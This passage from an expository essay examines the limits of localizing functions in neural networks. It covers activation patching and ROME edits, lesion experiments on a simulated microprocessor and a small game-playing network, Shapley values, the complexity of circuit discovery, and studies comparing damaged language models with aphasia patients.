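- The first neuron varies with x, but the output ignores it.
- The second neuron would affect the output, but it is always zero.
- The third neuron carries x to the output.

Suppose x = 1, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. A researcher wants to patch in the value from a run with x = 5, where the activations are (5, 0, 5). Patching the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, which matches the x = 5 run. The researcher could instead patch the direction that combines the first two neurons equally. The two runs differ by 4 in the first neuron and by 0 in the second, so the patch adds the average, 2, to both. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output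 is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

This patch works perfectly, although it never changes the only neuron that normally carries the information. It takes the difference between the runs from a neuron that has no effect on the output and transfers part of it to the dormant one. Patching either neuron alone would do nothing. The researcher therefore can't tell from the output which patch found the real mechanism, and optimizing patches only for their output does not favor the one that did.

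There are many ways for this to happen in an MLP layer. In GPT-2 XL, the matrix that ROME edits turns 6,400 activations into 1,600 outputs, so at least 4,800 independent directions in the activations have no effect on the layer's output. Activations along some of these directions may still differ between the Space Needle and the Eiffel Tower, as the first neuron does in the example.

The link to rank-one edits follows from a little algebra. Let k be the key for the Space Needle, k′ the key for some building in Paris, and u a direction of length 1. Patching the component along u from one run to the other changes the key to k + cu, where c = u·(k′ − k). The layer's output becomes

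- W(k + cu) = Wk + cWu

A rank-one edit that adds (Wu)aᵀ to W gives the output Wk + (a·k)Wu for the original key. If the researcher chooses a so that a·k = c, this output is identical to the patched output. So every successful patch of this kind, including one that works through a dormant pathway, corresponds to a rank-one edit with the same effect on that key. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue that this explains why fact edits can succeed in layers where tracing finds little.

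Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that that paper defines an illusion too broadly, because the definition also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions found in real models to the way Makelov, Lange and Nanda had trained and evaluated the patches. This is a reasonable objection to treating every such patch as misleading, and better training and testing may well rule out many bad ones. But a patch's success alone doesn't show that it works through the network's usual pathway, since in the three-neuron example a patch gives exactly the right output by the wrong route. Someone defending a localization claim still has to show that the network uses the pathway on ordinary inputs.

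### Why a stronger search gives weaker evidence

A successful edit is evidence that a fact is stored at the edited location only to the extent that the edit would be less likely to succeed if the fact were not stored there. A better procedure for searching for edits makes success more likely at every location, including those where the fact is not stored.

Suppose that a researcher thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a certain layer stores a fact. A strong editing method would succeed 99 percent of the time if the layer stores the fact and 96 percent of the time if it doesn't. After a successful edit, the probability that the layer stores the fact is

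- (0.30 × 0.99) / (0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.96) ≈ 0.31

The researcher has learned almost nothing. With the strong method, only a failure would be informative, and failures are rare. Suppose a cruder method would succeed 60 percent of the time at the right layer and 5 percent of the time elsewhere. A success with this method would raise the probability that the layer is the right one to about 84 percent. These success rates are made up, but those for the strong method are meant to resemble a method that works at nearly every layer.

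ROME's search is powerful because it can adjust all 1,600 components of v\* in GPT-2 XL. Newsome and colleagues did no such search when they stimulated area MT. They used the same current at every site, and when it had an effect, the effect almost always matched the direction they had predicted from their recordings. If they had instead adjusted the activity of every neuron at a site until the monkey reported leftward motion, the report would have shown only that the search had worked.

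Electrical stimulation is crude, which makes its spread hard to control but also makes a predicted effect more convincing. Researchers can intervene much more precisely in language models, so a successful edit is more likely to mislead them about where a fact is stored. ROME's power to change a model's answers is useful when that is the goal, but it also makes the method's successes poor evidence about storage.

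Using a weaker intervention does not fully solve the problem. The fixed steering vectors for truthfulness were weak enough to fail at random heads, but this result was also misleading because the vectors and the choice of heads came from the same data. A fair comparison uses the same search at each location, with the same limits on the size of the change.

### Optimized stimulation in monkeys

Neuroscientists have begun to optimize their interventions too. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2026), Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues used an artificial neural network to plan stimulation of the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects. In the long term, they aim to build a prosthesis that would let blind people see objects such as faces instead of simple shapes.

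The team worked with two macaques that had grids of electrodes in this region. The artificial network arranges its units on a sheet so that neighboring units respond to similar things, roughly as in the cortex. The team recorded each monkey's responses to 4,000 images and found the position on the sheet that best matched its electrode grid. They then simulated current at different sites and selected combinations of site and images for which the network predicted a large effect. In the real task, the monkey saw one image from a series of seven that changed gradually between two extremes, and chose which extreme it resembled more. The team applied current on a random half of the trials.

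The results came from two experiments that each supported a different half of the claim:

| | Predicted and actual shifts correlated? | Choices shifted in the intended direction overall? |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, both monkeys | Yes (r = 0.58 and 0.53) | No significant shift |
| Experiment 2, one monkey | No | Yes (p = 0.043) |

For the second experiment, the published paper reports only that the correlation was not significant, while the 2025 preprint by Mehrer and colleagues gives it as 0.09. The team tested 13 sites in this monkey in the first experiment and 9 in the second. They attribute this to the deteriorating signal from the implants, which surgeons have since removed.

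This search was much weaker than ROME's. It took place in the artificial network, which explained at most 27 percent of the variance in the recorded responses, so a solution that exploits a quirk of the network may have no effect in the monkey. The team also couldn't shape the activity of individual neurons, only choose where to stimulate and what to show. A success in the monkey is therefore harder to achieve than a successful edit, and more informative.

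But the experiments had no comparison with randomly chosen sites and images, so we can't tell how much the model's choices mattered. Mehrer and colleagues name this comparison as a next step, and it would become more important as the methods improve. If future implants could control thousands of neurons separately, and software adjusted the pattern until a monkey reported a face, the report would no longer be good evidence that the stimulated region normally represents faces. This would hardly matter for a prosthesis, since the patient only needs to see the face.

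### What localization may still be good for

In defense of the original work, Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact, so they would have expected edits to work at several of them. Hase and colleagues found that edits worked over a wider range, from layer 1 to layer 25 of 28. The conjecture could be stretched to cover that range, but successful edits would then no longer be evidence for it.

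A better defense, from Hase and colleagues, is that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing shows where the model's activations carry information about a fact as it processes a prompt. Editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Tracing could be right about where the information is carried even if it doesn't help researchers choose which weights to edit. It also drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. But on this view, researchers can't use a successful edit to confirm a trace, as Meng and colleagues tried to do.

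A third defense is that changing one answer is too easy a test. Location may matter more if the aim is to remove a fact so thoroughly that nobody can recover it. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, compared ways of choosing which weights to train in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. One approach, which they call output tracing and which includes causal tracing, ranks components by their effect on the final answer. The other looks for the MLP layers that add information about a subject before later components extract it for the answer.

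For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they found these fact-lookup layers by training a probe at each layer and noting where probe accuracy rose rapidly. For the more varied facts in CounterFact, they first identified the components that directly affect the answer, then the MLP layers that act through them. They fine-tuned only the selected components and kept the number of trainable weights the same whether they chose the components by output tracing, by fact lookup or at random.

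The researchers tested the edited models on more than the prompts used in training. They checked whether the original answer returned in a multiple-choice format. They also retrained the edited models on half of the original facts and checked whether the other half came back, which would suggest that the edit had only suppressed those facts. Edits to the fact-lookup layers held up better on both tests and had fewer side effects. Edits based on output tracing often performed the same as or worse than training the whole model.

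This result is the best evidence here that knowing a mechanism can help with editing. It also fits the overriding example, since an edit to the components that extract the answer could block one route to the fact and leave others open. But the result gives little support to causal tracing, which was one of the methods that did badly. Guo and colleagues did better by examining the intermediate steps of recall as well as the final answer.

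Later work has not settled how general this advantage is. *SoK* (2025), a survey of methods for making language models forget, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly selected regions removed knowledge just as well as changing regions chosen by localization. The conflict with Guo and colleagues may depend on what counts as removal, since a fact that has disappeared from ordinary answers can still come back after retraining.

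Knowing where a fact is stored would help researchers test methods that claim to find it. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that researchers can't get this knowledge by grading one localization method against another, because that only measures whether the two agree. It introduces a testbed in which the individual weights that store the knowledge are known. A method that fails on such a testbed has a problem, but one that passes might still fail on facts that a model learned in ordinary training. This could happen if knowledge that researchers place in chosen weights is unusually prominent there, as Youssef and colleagues suspected of edited facts.

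## What testing every component can and cannot show

A researcher who edits one layer and gets the intended answer can't tell how many other layers would have worked as well. One remedy is to test every component the same way and compare the results. Nobody can do this in a mammal's brain, but it is possible in a transformer with open weights. It is also possible in a simulated computer chip, where engineers already know what every part does and so can check the conclusions.

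### Removing every transistor from a chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers such as the Apple I. The simulation includes all 3,510 transistors and is accurate enough to run video games. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games.

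Some of these transistors were necessary for just one game. Jonas and Kording describe this finding as "grossly misleading", because transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game. Suppose one transistor helps carry a digit when the chip adds two numbers. If only Donkey Kong needs that carry while it starts, removing the transistor stops only Donkey Kong. Calling it a Donkey Kong transistor would still be misleading, because a fourth game might need it too.

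Recording from the chip was similarly misleading. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although the examples that Jonas and Kording present have no direct role in setting that brightness.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests that lesions to the chip would have been more informative if it had performed a single operation repeatedly, so that the behavior matched something the parts do. Ablating parts of a transformer has the same limitation. If ablating an attention head makes the model answer incorrectly about the Space Needle but not about two other buildings, the head may still store nothing about the Space Needle. It may help with names that the tokenizer splits into several pieces, and the other two names may not need that help.

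Correctly identifying the component a function depends on can still leave open how that function works. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable from 2014, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged with a hammer. She picks out the few whose only problem is video output and finds that their damage overlaps on the video card. She rightly concludes that the card is necessary for the display, but she still doesn't know how the computer produces a picture.

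### A small lesion that does more harm than a large one

Testing parts one at a time can also rank them wrongly, even when the behavior is well chosen. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, showed this with a network of only 19 neurons that plays Space Invaders. Twelve input neurons receive a compressed description of two successive frames, and six output neurons represent the possible actions, including doing nothing. An evolutionary algorithm set both the wiring and the weights.

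The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human player. It scored 175 when Fakhar and Hilgetag fed it noise instead of the game, so although it played poorly, it had clearly learned to use the game input.

The team first silenced one neuron at a time. Most of these lesions, including that of neuron 0, barely changed the score. Silencing either of two input neurons made the score much worse, and silencing either of two other neurons improved it.

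Then they cut one connection at a time. The most damaging cut was to the connection from neuron 0 to itself. This is odd, because removing neuron 0 removes that connection and the neuron's ten other connections, yet does no harm.

The explanation is that neuron 0 is the output for doing nothing. Input neuron −4 excites it, while its connection to itself inhibits it and keeps it from winning against the other actions. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 becomes overactive and the player freezes. Removing the whole neuron prevents this. Cutting only the connection from neuron −4 is harmless, and cutting it along with the self-connection restores the score.

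Neuroscientists call this kind of recovery, where a second lesion partly or completely restores a function that a first lesion disrupted, the Sprague effect. In the classic case, cats that had lost visual cortex on one side stopped responding to objects in the opposite half of the visual field. They responded again after a second lesion to a midbrain area on the other side of the brain. One theory is that the first lesion lets a competing region inhibit the function too strongly, and the second lesion removes that inhibition.

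In a living brain, changes in synapses could contribute to the recovery. Fakhar and Hilgetag kept every weight fixed, so competition between parts was enough to produce it. The same could happen in a transformer. Suppose that head A raises the logit of "Paris" by 6, head B lowers it by 4, and the rest of the network raises "Seattle" by 3:

| Heads removed | Logit of "Seattle" | Logit of "Paris" | Answer |
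|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | Seattle |
| A | 3 | −4 | Seattle |
| B | 3 | 6 | Paris |
| A and B | 3 | 0 | Seattle |

Head B contributes nothing to "Seattle" and only cancels a mistake that head A introduces. A researcher who removed one head at a time would find that the model still answers "Seattle" without A but not without B, and could naturally but wrongly infer that B holds the fact.

### Sharing the credit among parts

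Fakhar and Hilgetag compared single lesions with a method that removes parts in many combinations. It uses the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides the result of a joint effort among the participants. Imagine starting with every part removed and putting them back one at a time in random order. Each part gets credit for the change in score when it returns:

- Shapley value of part i = average, over all orders, of v(S with i) − v(S)

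Here S is the set of parts already in place when i is added back, and v is the score of a network with only those parts. The values of all the parts add up to the intact network's score minus the score with every part removed.

Suppose a behavior works as long as at least one of two parts is intact, and it scores 1 when it works and 0 when it fails. Removing either part alone changes nothing, so each has a single-lesion effect of zero, but removing both stops the behavior. If both are removed and then restored one at a time, the first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each part comes first in half of the possible orders, so its average contribution, the Shapley value, is 1/2.

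The method also detects the conflict between heads A and B above. If "Seattle" scores 1 and "Paris" scores 0, the score is 1 with both heads missing. Restoring A first lowers the score to 0, and restoring B then raises it back to 1. If B is restored first, the score stays at 1 throughout. Averaged over the two orders, the effect is −1/2 for A and +1/2 for B, whereas single lesions showed no effect for A.

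In the Space Invaders network, neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value of any neuron, and its self-connection had the highest value of any connection. The connection from neuron −4 to neuron 0 had a large negative value, although cutting it alone had made almost no difference. The competition for control of the player explains the values of both connections. It explains neuron 0's own rank less directly, because removing the neuron also removes its self-connection.

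Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion disturbed the correlations between neurons' activity. Lesions that disturbed these correlations more also tended to lower the score more, but neither measure agreed with the Shapley values. Two measures of the same single lesions can miss the same effects, and their agreement then makes the ranking look more reliable than it is.

### What a Shapley value leaves out

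Two parts each have a Shapley value of 1/2 whether a behavior needs both of them or can run on either one. When it needs both, the part restored second gets all the credit, and each part comes second in half of the possible orders. Shapley values therefore can't distinguish parts that work together from parts that back each other up. Single lesions can, because removing one part stops the behavior only if it needs both.

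To separate these cases, Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated an interaction score for pairs of connections. They took the contribution of the two parts together and subtracted the contribution of each part when the other was missing. The score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the two backups, which indicates redundancy, and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the two partners, which indicates that they depend on each other.

The average also gives a lot of weight to badly damaged networks because, on average, half of the other parts are still missing when a part returns. This can hide the redundancy that joint lesions are supposed to reveal. Suppose a network has 144 heads, of which 142 are essential and the other two back each other up. A backup gets credit only if it returns after all 142 essential heads and before the other backup, which happens in one order out of 20,592. Its Shapley value is therefore about 0.005 percent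 of the total, compared with 0.7 percent for each essential head, even though removing both backups ends the behavior.

Fakhar and Hilgetag acknowledge that a Shapley value doesn't explain what a part does. They found out how neuron 0 worked by following the activity of the few neurons they had singled out using these values.

### The number of possible lesions

GPT-2 Small, the model that completes the sentence about John and Mary, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Testing them one at a time takes 144 ablations. Testing every pair takes 10,296, every group of three takes 487,344, and every possible subset takes 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³. At a billion ablations per second, testing every subset would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years. These counts are for one prompt and cover only whole heads, not parts of heads or the MLP layers. The larger GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons, which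 form about 47 billion pairs.

Sampling avoids most of this work. Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000 random orders for individual parts, but only 100 for pairs because pairs took more computation. Sampling 1,000 orders for 144 heads takes about 144,000 runs per prompt, which is feasible for a small model. A sample gives a good estimate of an average but can easily miss a rare combination. If only one pair out of 10,296 matters, a random sample of 1,000 pairs has about a 10 percent chance of including it.

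Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that many versions of the search for a small sufficient circuit are NP-hard. A sufficient circuit, in their sense, is a subset of a network's neurons that reproduces the network's behavior on its own. Unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no algorithm, however clever, can solve every case of these problems in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

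Many of these problems stay hard even if the network has few layers. They are also provably hard to approximate, whether the method must find a circuit close to the smallest possible size or is allowed to fail occasionally.

The results concern the worst case, and the networks that researchers study may be easier to analyze. They also apply to multi-layer perceptrons with every neuron treated as a separate unit. A transformer contains multi-layer perceptrons, but an analysis that treats whole layers as units has far fewer subsets to consider.

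Adolfi and colleagues also found that some questions are easy to answer. One is how to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal makes the circuit fail. A researcher can put the network's neurons in a fixed order of removal, test the network with half of them gone, then keep halving the range in which the failure must lie. For the MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, this takes about 19 tests. But the resulting circuit may contain thousands of superfluous neurons, and a different order of removal would probably lead to a different circuit.

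Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) report in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* that finding circuits would remain intractable even if neuroscientists overcame their many practical obstacles. With a transformer, researchers avoid the work of measuring but still face much the same search.

### When several explanations fit

Even if a researcher could complete the search, there may be more than one correct result. If two parts are redundant, each is a sufficient circuit of the smallest possible size, and neither is necessary. A researcher who stops at the first success will report one of them as the mechanism, and which one may depend only on the order of testing. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that researchers can find several distinct circuits for the same language-model behavior, depending on how they do the analysis.

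Even the same neurons can support more than one account. Take a network that decides whether exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. It has two hidden neurons, h₁ = A + B and h₂, which is 1 only if both inputs are. Its output is h₁ − 2h₂:

| A, B | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One description is that the network counts the inputs that are 1 and subtracts 2 if both are. Another is that it computes whether at least one input is 1 (h₁ − h₂) and subtracts 1 if both are. Both descriptions are right for every input, and both correctly predict what happens when a researcher changes one of the quantities they mention and holds the other fixed. They differ over whether the network represents "at least one input is 1", and no further experiment on its answers will settle that.

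Either description is adequate for predicting or controlling the network. Localizing a function requires more, because it means claiming that the function belongs to a particular part.

### Double dissociation

If one patient can name tools but not animals, animals may just be harder to name. A second patient with the reverse problem rules that out, so this pattern, called a double dissociation, is stronger evidence than a single deficit. Researchers have often gone further and taken double dissociations as evidence that the brain has a separate module for each task.

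The psychologist Martha Farah criticized this step in 1994, arguing that it assumes locality, meaning that damage to one part leaves the other parts working as before. If the parts interact, the patient's behavior reflects how the whole system works after the damage, so a selective deficit need not mean that the damaged part did only that job. Locality clearly failed in the songbirds that couldn't sing normally while a drug silenced Nif.

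A year later, David Plaut examined a double dissociation in an artificial network that pronounced words through their meaning. Some damage impaired its pronunciation of abstract words more, and other damage impaired its pronunciation of concrete words more, though the network had no separate component for either kind. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) credits Plaut and Shallice's earlier work on such networks with showing that graded damage can produce crossed deficits without separate modules.

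The dissociation between two tasks can look absolute even when both parts tested serve both tasks. Suppose that parts A and B both contribute to tasks X and Y. A supplies 80 percent of the signal for X and 20 percent for Y, and B does the reverse. Each task succeeds if at least half of its signal remains. Removing A makes only X fail, and removing B makes only Y fail.

In the microprocessor, a transistor necessary only for Donkey Kong and another necessary only for Space Invaders form a perfect double dissociation, even though the chip has no module for either game. Fakhar and Hilgetag add that a double dissociation is still two separate single lesions, so it can miss the same interactions that single lesions miss.

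A double dissociation is still evidence that two tasks depend on the system in different ways. Researchers need further evidence, such as a prediction about what each part computes, before concluding that the tasks have separate modules.

### Looking for a language network

Several recent studies have applied the lesion method to language models. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a procedure that neuroscientists use to find the language areas of a person's brain. They gave models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words, and recorded the output of every layer. They selected the units whose response to sentences most exceeded their response to made-up words. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, they chose from 131,072 units.

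In ten models, the team ablated between 0.125 and 1 percent of units, starting with the most language-selective. As a control, they ablated the same number of units chosen at random from the rest, three times for each model. They then ran three sets of language tests. Ablating 0.125 percent of units lowered scores by 0.8 standard deviations if the units were language-selective and by 0.1 if they were random. After losing the most language-selective 1 percent of its units, one model continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool", though it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" after losing as many random units.

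The team chose the units with one set of texts and tested them on others, which is a much stronger design than searching for the lesion that does the most damage. The control is the weak point because it uses random units, which show what an average unit does. The selected units may differ from these in other ways, such as how active they are or how heavily later layers rely on them, so random units matched on those properties would be a better comparison. The team also set parts of the residual stream to zero, which interrupts signals that are only passing through, as a suction lesion does.

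The evidence from language models lacks the other half of a double dissociation. People with damage confined to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs. AlKhamissi and colleagues found no such separation in language models. A model that loses its language units can't process the question, so it fails every test given as text. The result therefore can't distinguish units specialized for language from units that every task depends on.

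The team also used similar comparisons to look for units specialized in reasoning and in understanding other people's beliefs. Ablating these units had a specific effect in only three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for beliefs. The team used a single test for each ability, and no model had more than 13 billion weights, so larger models might give a clearer answer.

### Comparing damaged models with stroke patients

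Aphasia is a loss of language ability caused by brain damage, often a stroke. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, published in February, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) used records of patients with aphasia as an outside standard for judging damage to a language model. The procedure has four steps:

1. The team trained statistical models to predict the damage in each of 24 brain regions from the kinds of errors a patient makes, such as "goat" for "sheep". They used 214 patients for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion.
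2. They added random noise to weights in one layer at a time of a 13-billion-weight model that handles both images and text, then gave it the same tests.
3. They used the statistical models to convert its errors into a predicted brain lesion.
4. They compared this prediction with the average lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar, and with the lesions of random groups of five.

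The predicted lesion matched the similar patients better than the random ones in 67.1 percent of 1,987 naming conditions and 68.3 percent of 2,228 sentence conditions. On average, the correlation improved only slightly, by 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentences.

This test reveals little about how the language model is organized. Steps 3 and 4 start from the same list of errors and use data from the same patients, and neither step uses the layer that the researchers damaged. If patients with similar errors tend to have similar lesions, an invented list that resembles real patients' errors should also pass. A control with invented lists would show how much the language model contributes to the result.

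Fridriksson and colleagues raise a similar concern about another finding. Their statistical models predicted damage to one set of brain pathways from the language model's errors of meaning and to another set from its errors of sound, as in people. They caution that this pattern may come from the patients on whom they trained the statistical models. They also say their results leave open whether the brain and the language model share any internal organization. Several members of the team have patents or financial interests related to the method.

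### Symptoms in detail

Roll and colleagues compared the symptoms directly, without translating them into brain regions. They tested 2,528 different lesions, each made by setting some or all of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero. They used five models from three families, each with about 1 billion weights. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked for 21 symptoms of aphasia in the damaged models' answers and in 6,000 texts from people with and without aphasia.

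Lesions to attention and MLP layers had slightly different effects. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8 percent of answers after attention lesions and 59.4 percent after MLP lesions. MLP lesions led more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention lesions caused relatively more fluency problems and sound-related errors. This difference in symptoms persisted when the team matched lesions for overall severity, replaced weights with their averages instead of zero, or used a different scoring model. But it was small. The overall distance between the two symptom profiles was 3.7 percentage points, or 8.1 when the lesion removed a whole matrix. Overlapping contributions, as in the example with parts A and B, could easily produce a difference like this.

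The comparison with people showed larger differences:

| Symptom | Texts from people | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Roll and colleagues acknowledge that always choosing the most probable next token may have inflated the number of loops. The symptoms also combined differently in models than in people. In a subset that human experts scored, 50 of 306 texts from people fitted a classic aphasia syndrome, compared with none of 255 from models.

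Earlier studies reported that damaged language models reproduce particular types of aphasia. Roll and colleagues also found that some lesions produced symptoms closer to one human type than to others. But one type will always be the closest match, even when the resemblance is poor. They conclude that the full pattern of symptoms differs too much between models and people to equate parts of a transformer with areas of the brain.

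The two aphasia studies differ on which layers matter most. Fridriksson and colleagues found that damage to the first five layers had relatively little effect, whereas Roll and colleagues found the early layers most important and saw almost no symptoms from lesions in the last 30 percent of the network. Both patterns could be real, since the studies used different models, tests and kinds of damage. The discrepancy could also come from the choice of lesion, because multiplying a weight by random noise disturbs a network differently from setting it to zero.

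Roll and colleagues also tested larger models. In one with 7 billion weights, ablating a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, but the difference between attention and MLP lesions reappeared when they damaged several layers at once. Removing a quarter of the weights in one type of MLP matrix caused repetition loops in 41 percent of answers, compared with 2 percent for one type of attention matrix. Testing that model one layer at a time would have suggested that no layer mattered. Redundancy or self-repair could explain why damaging a single layer had no detectable effect, and may make single lesions less informative as models grow.
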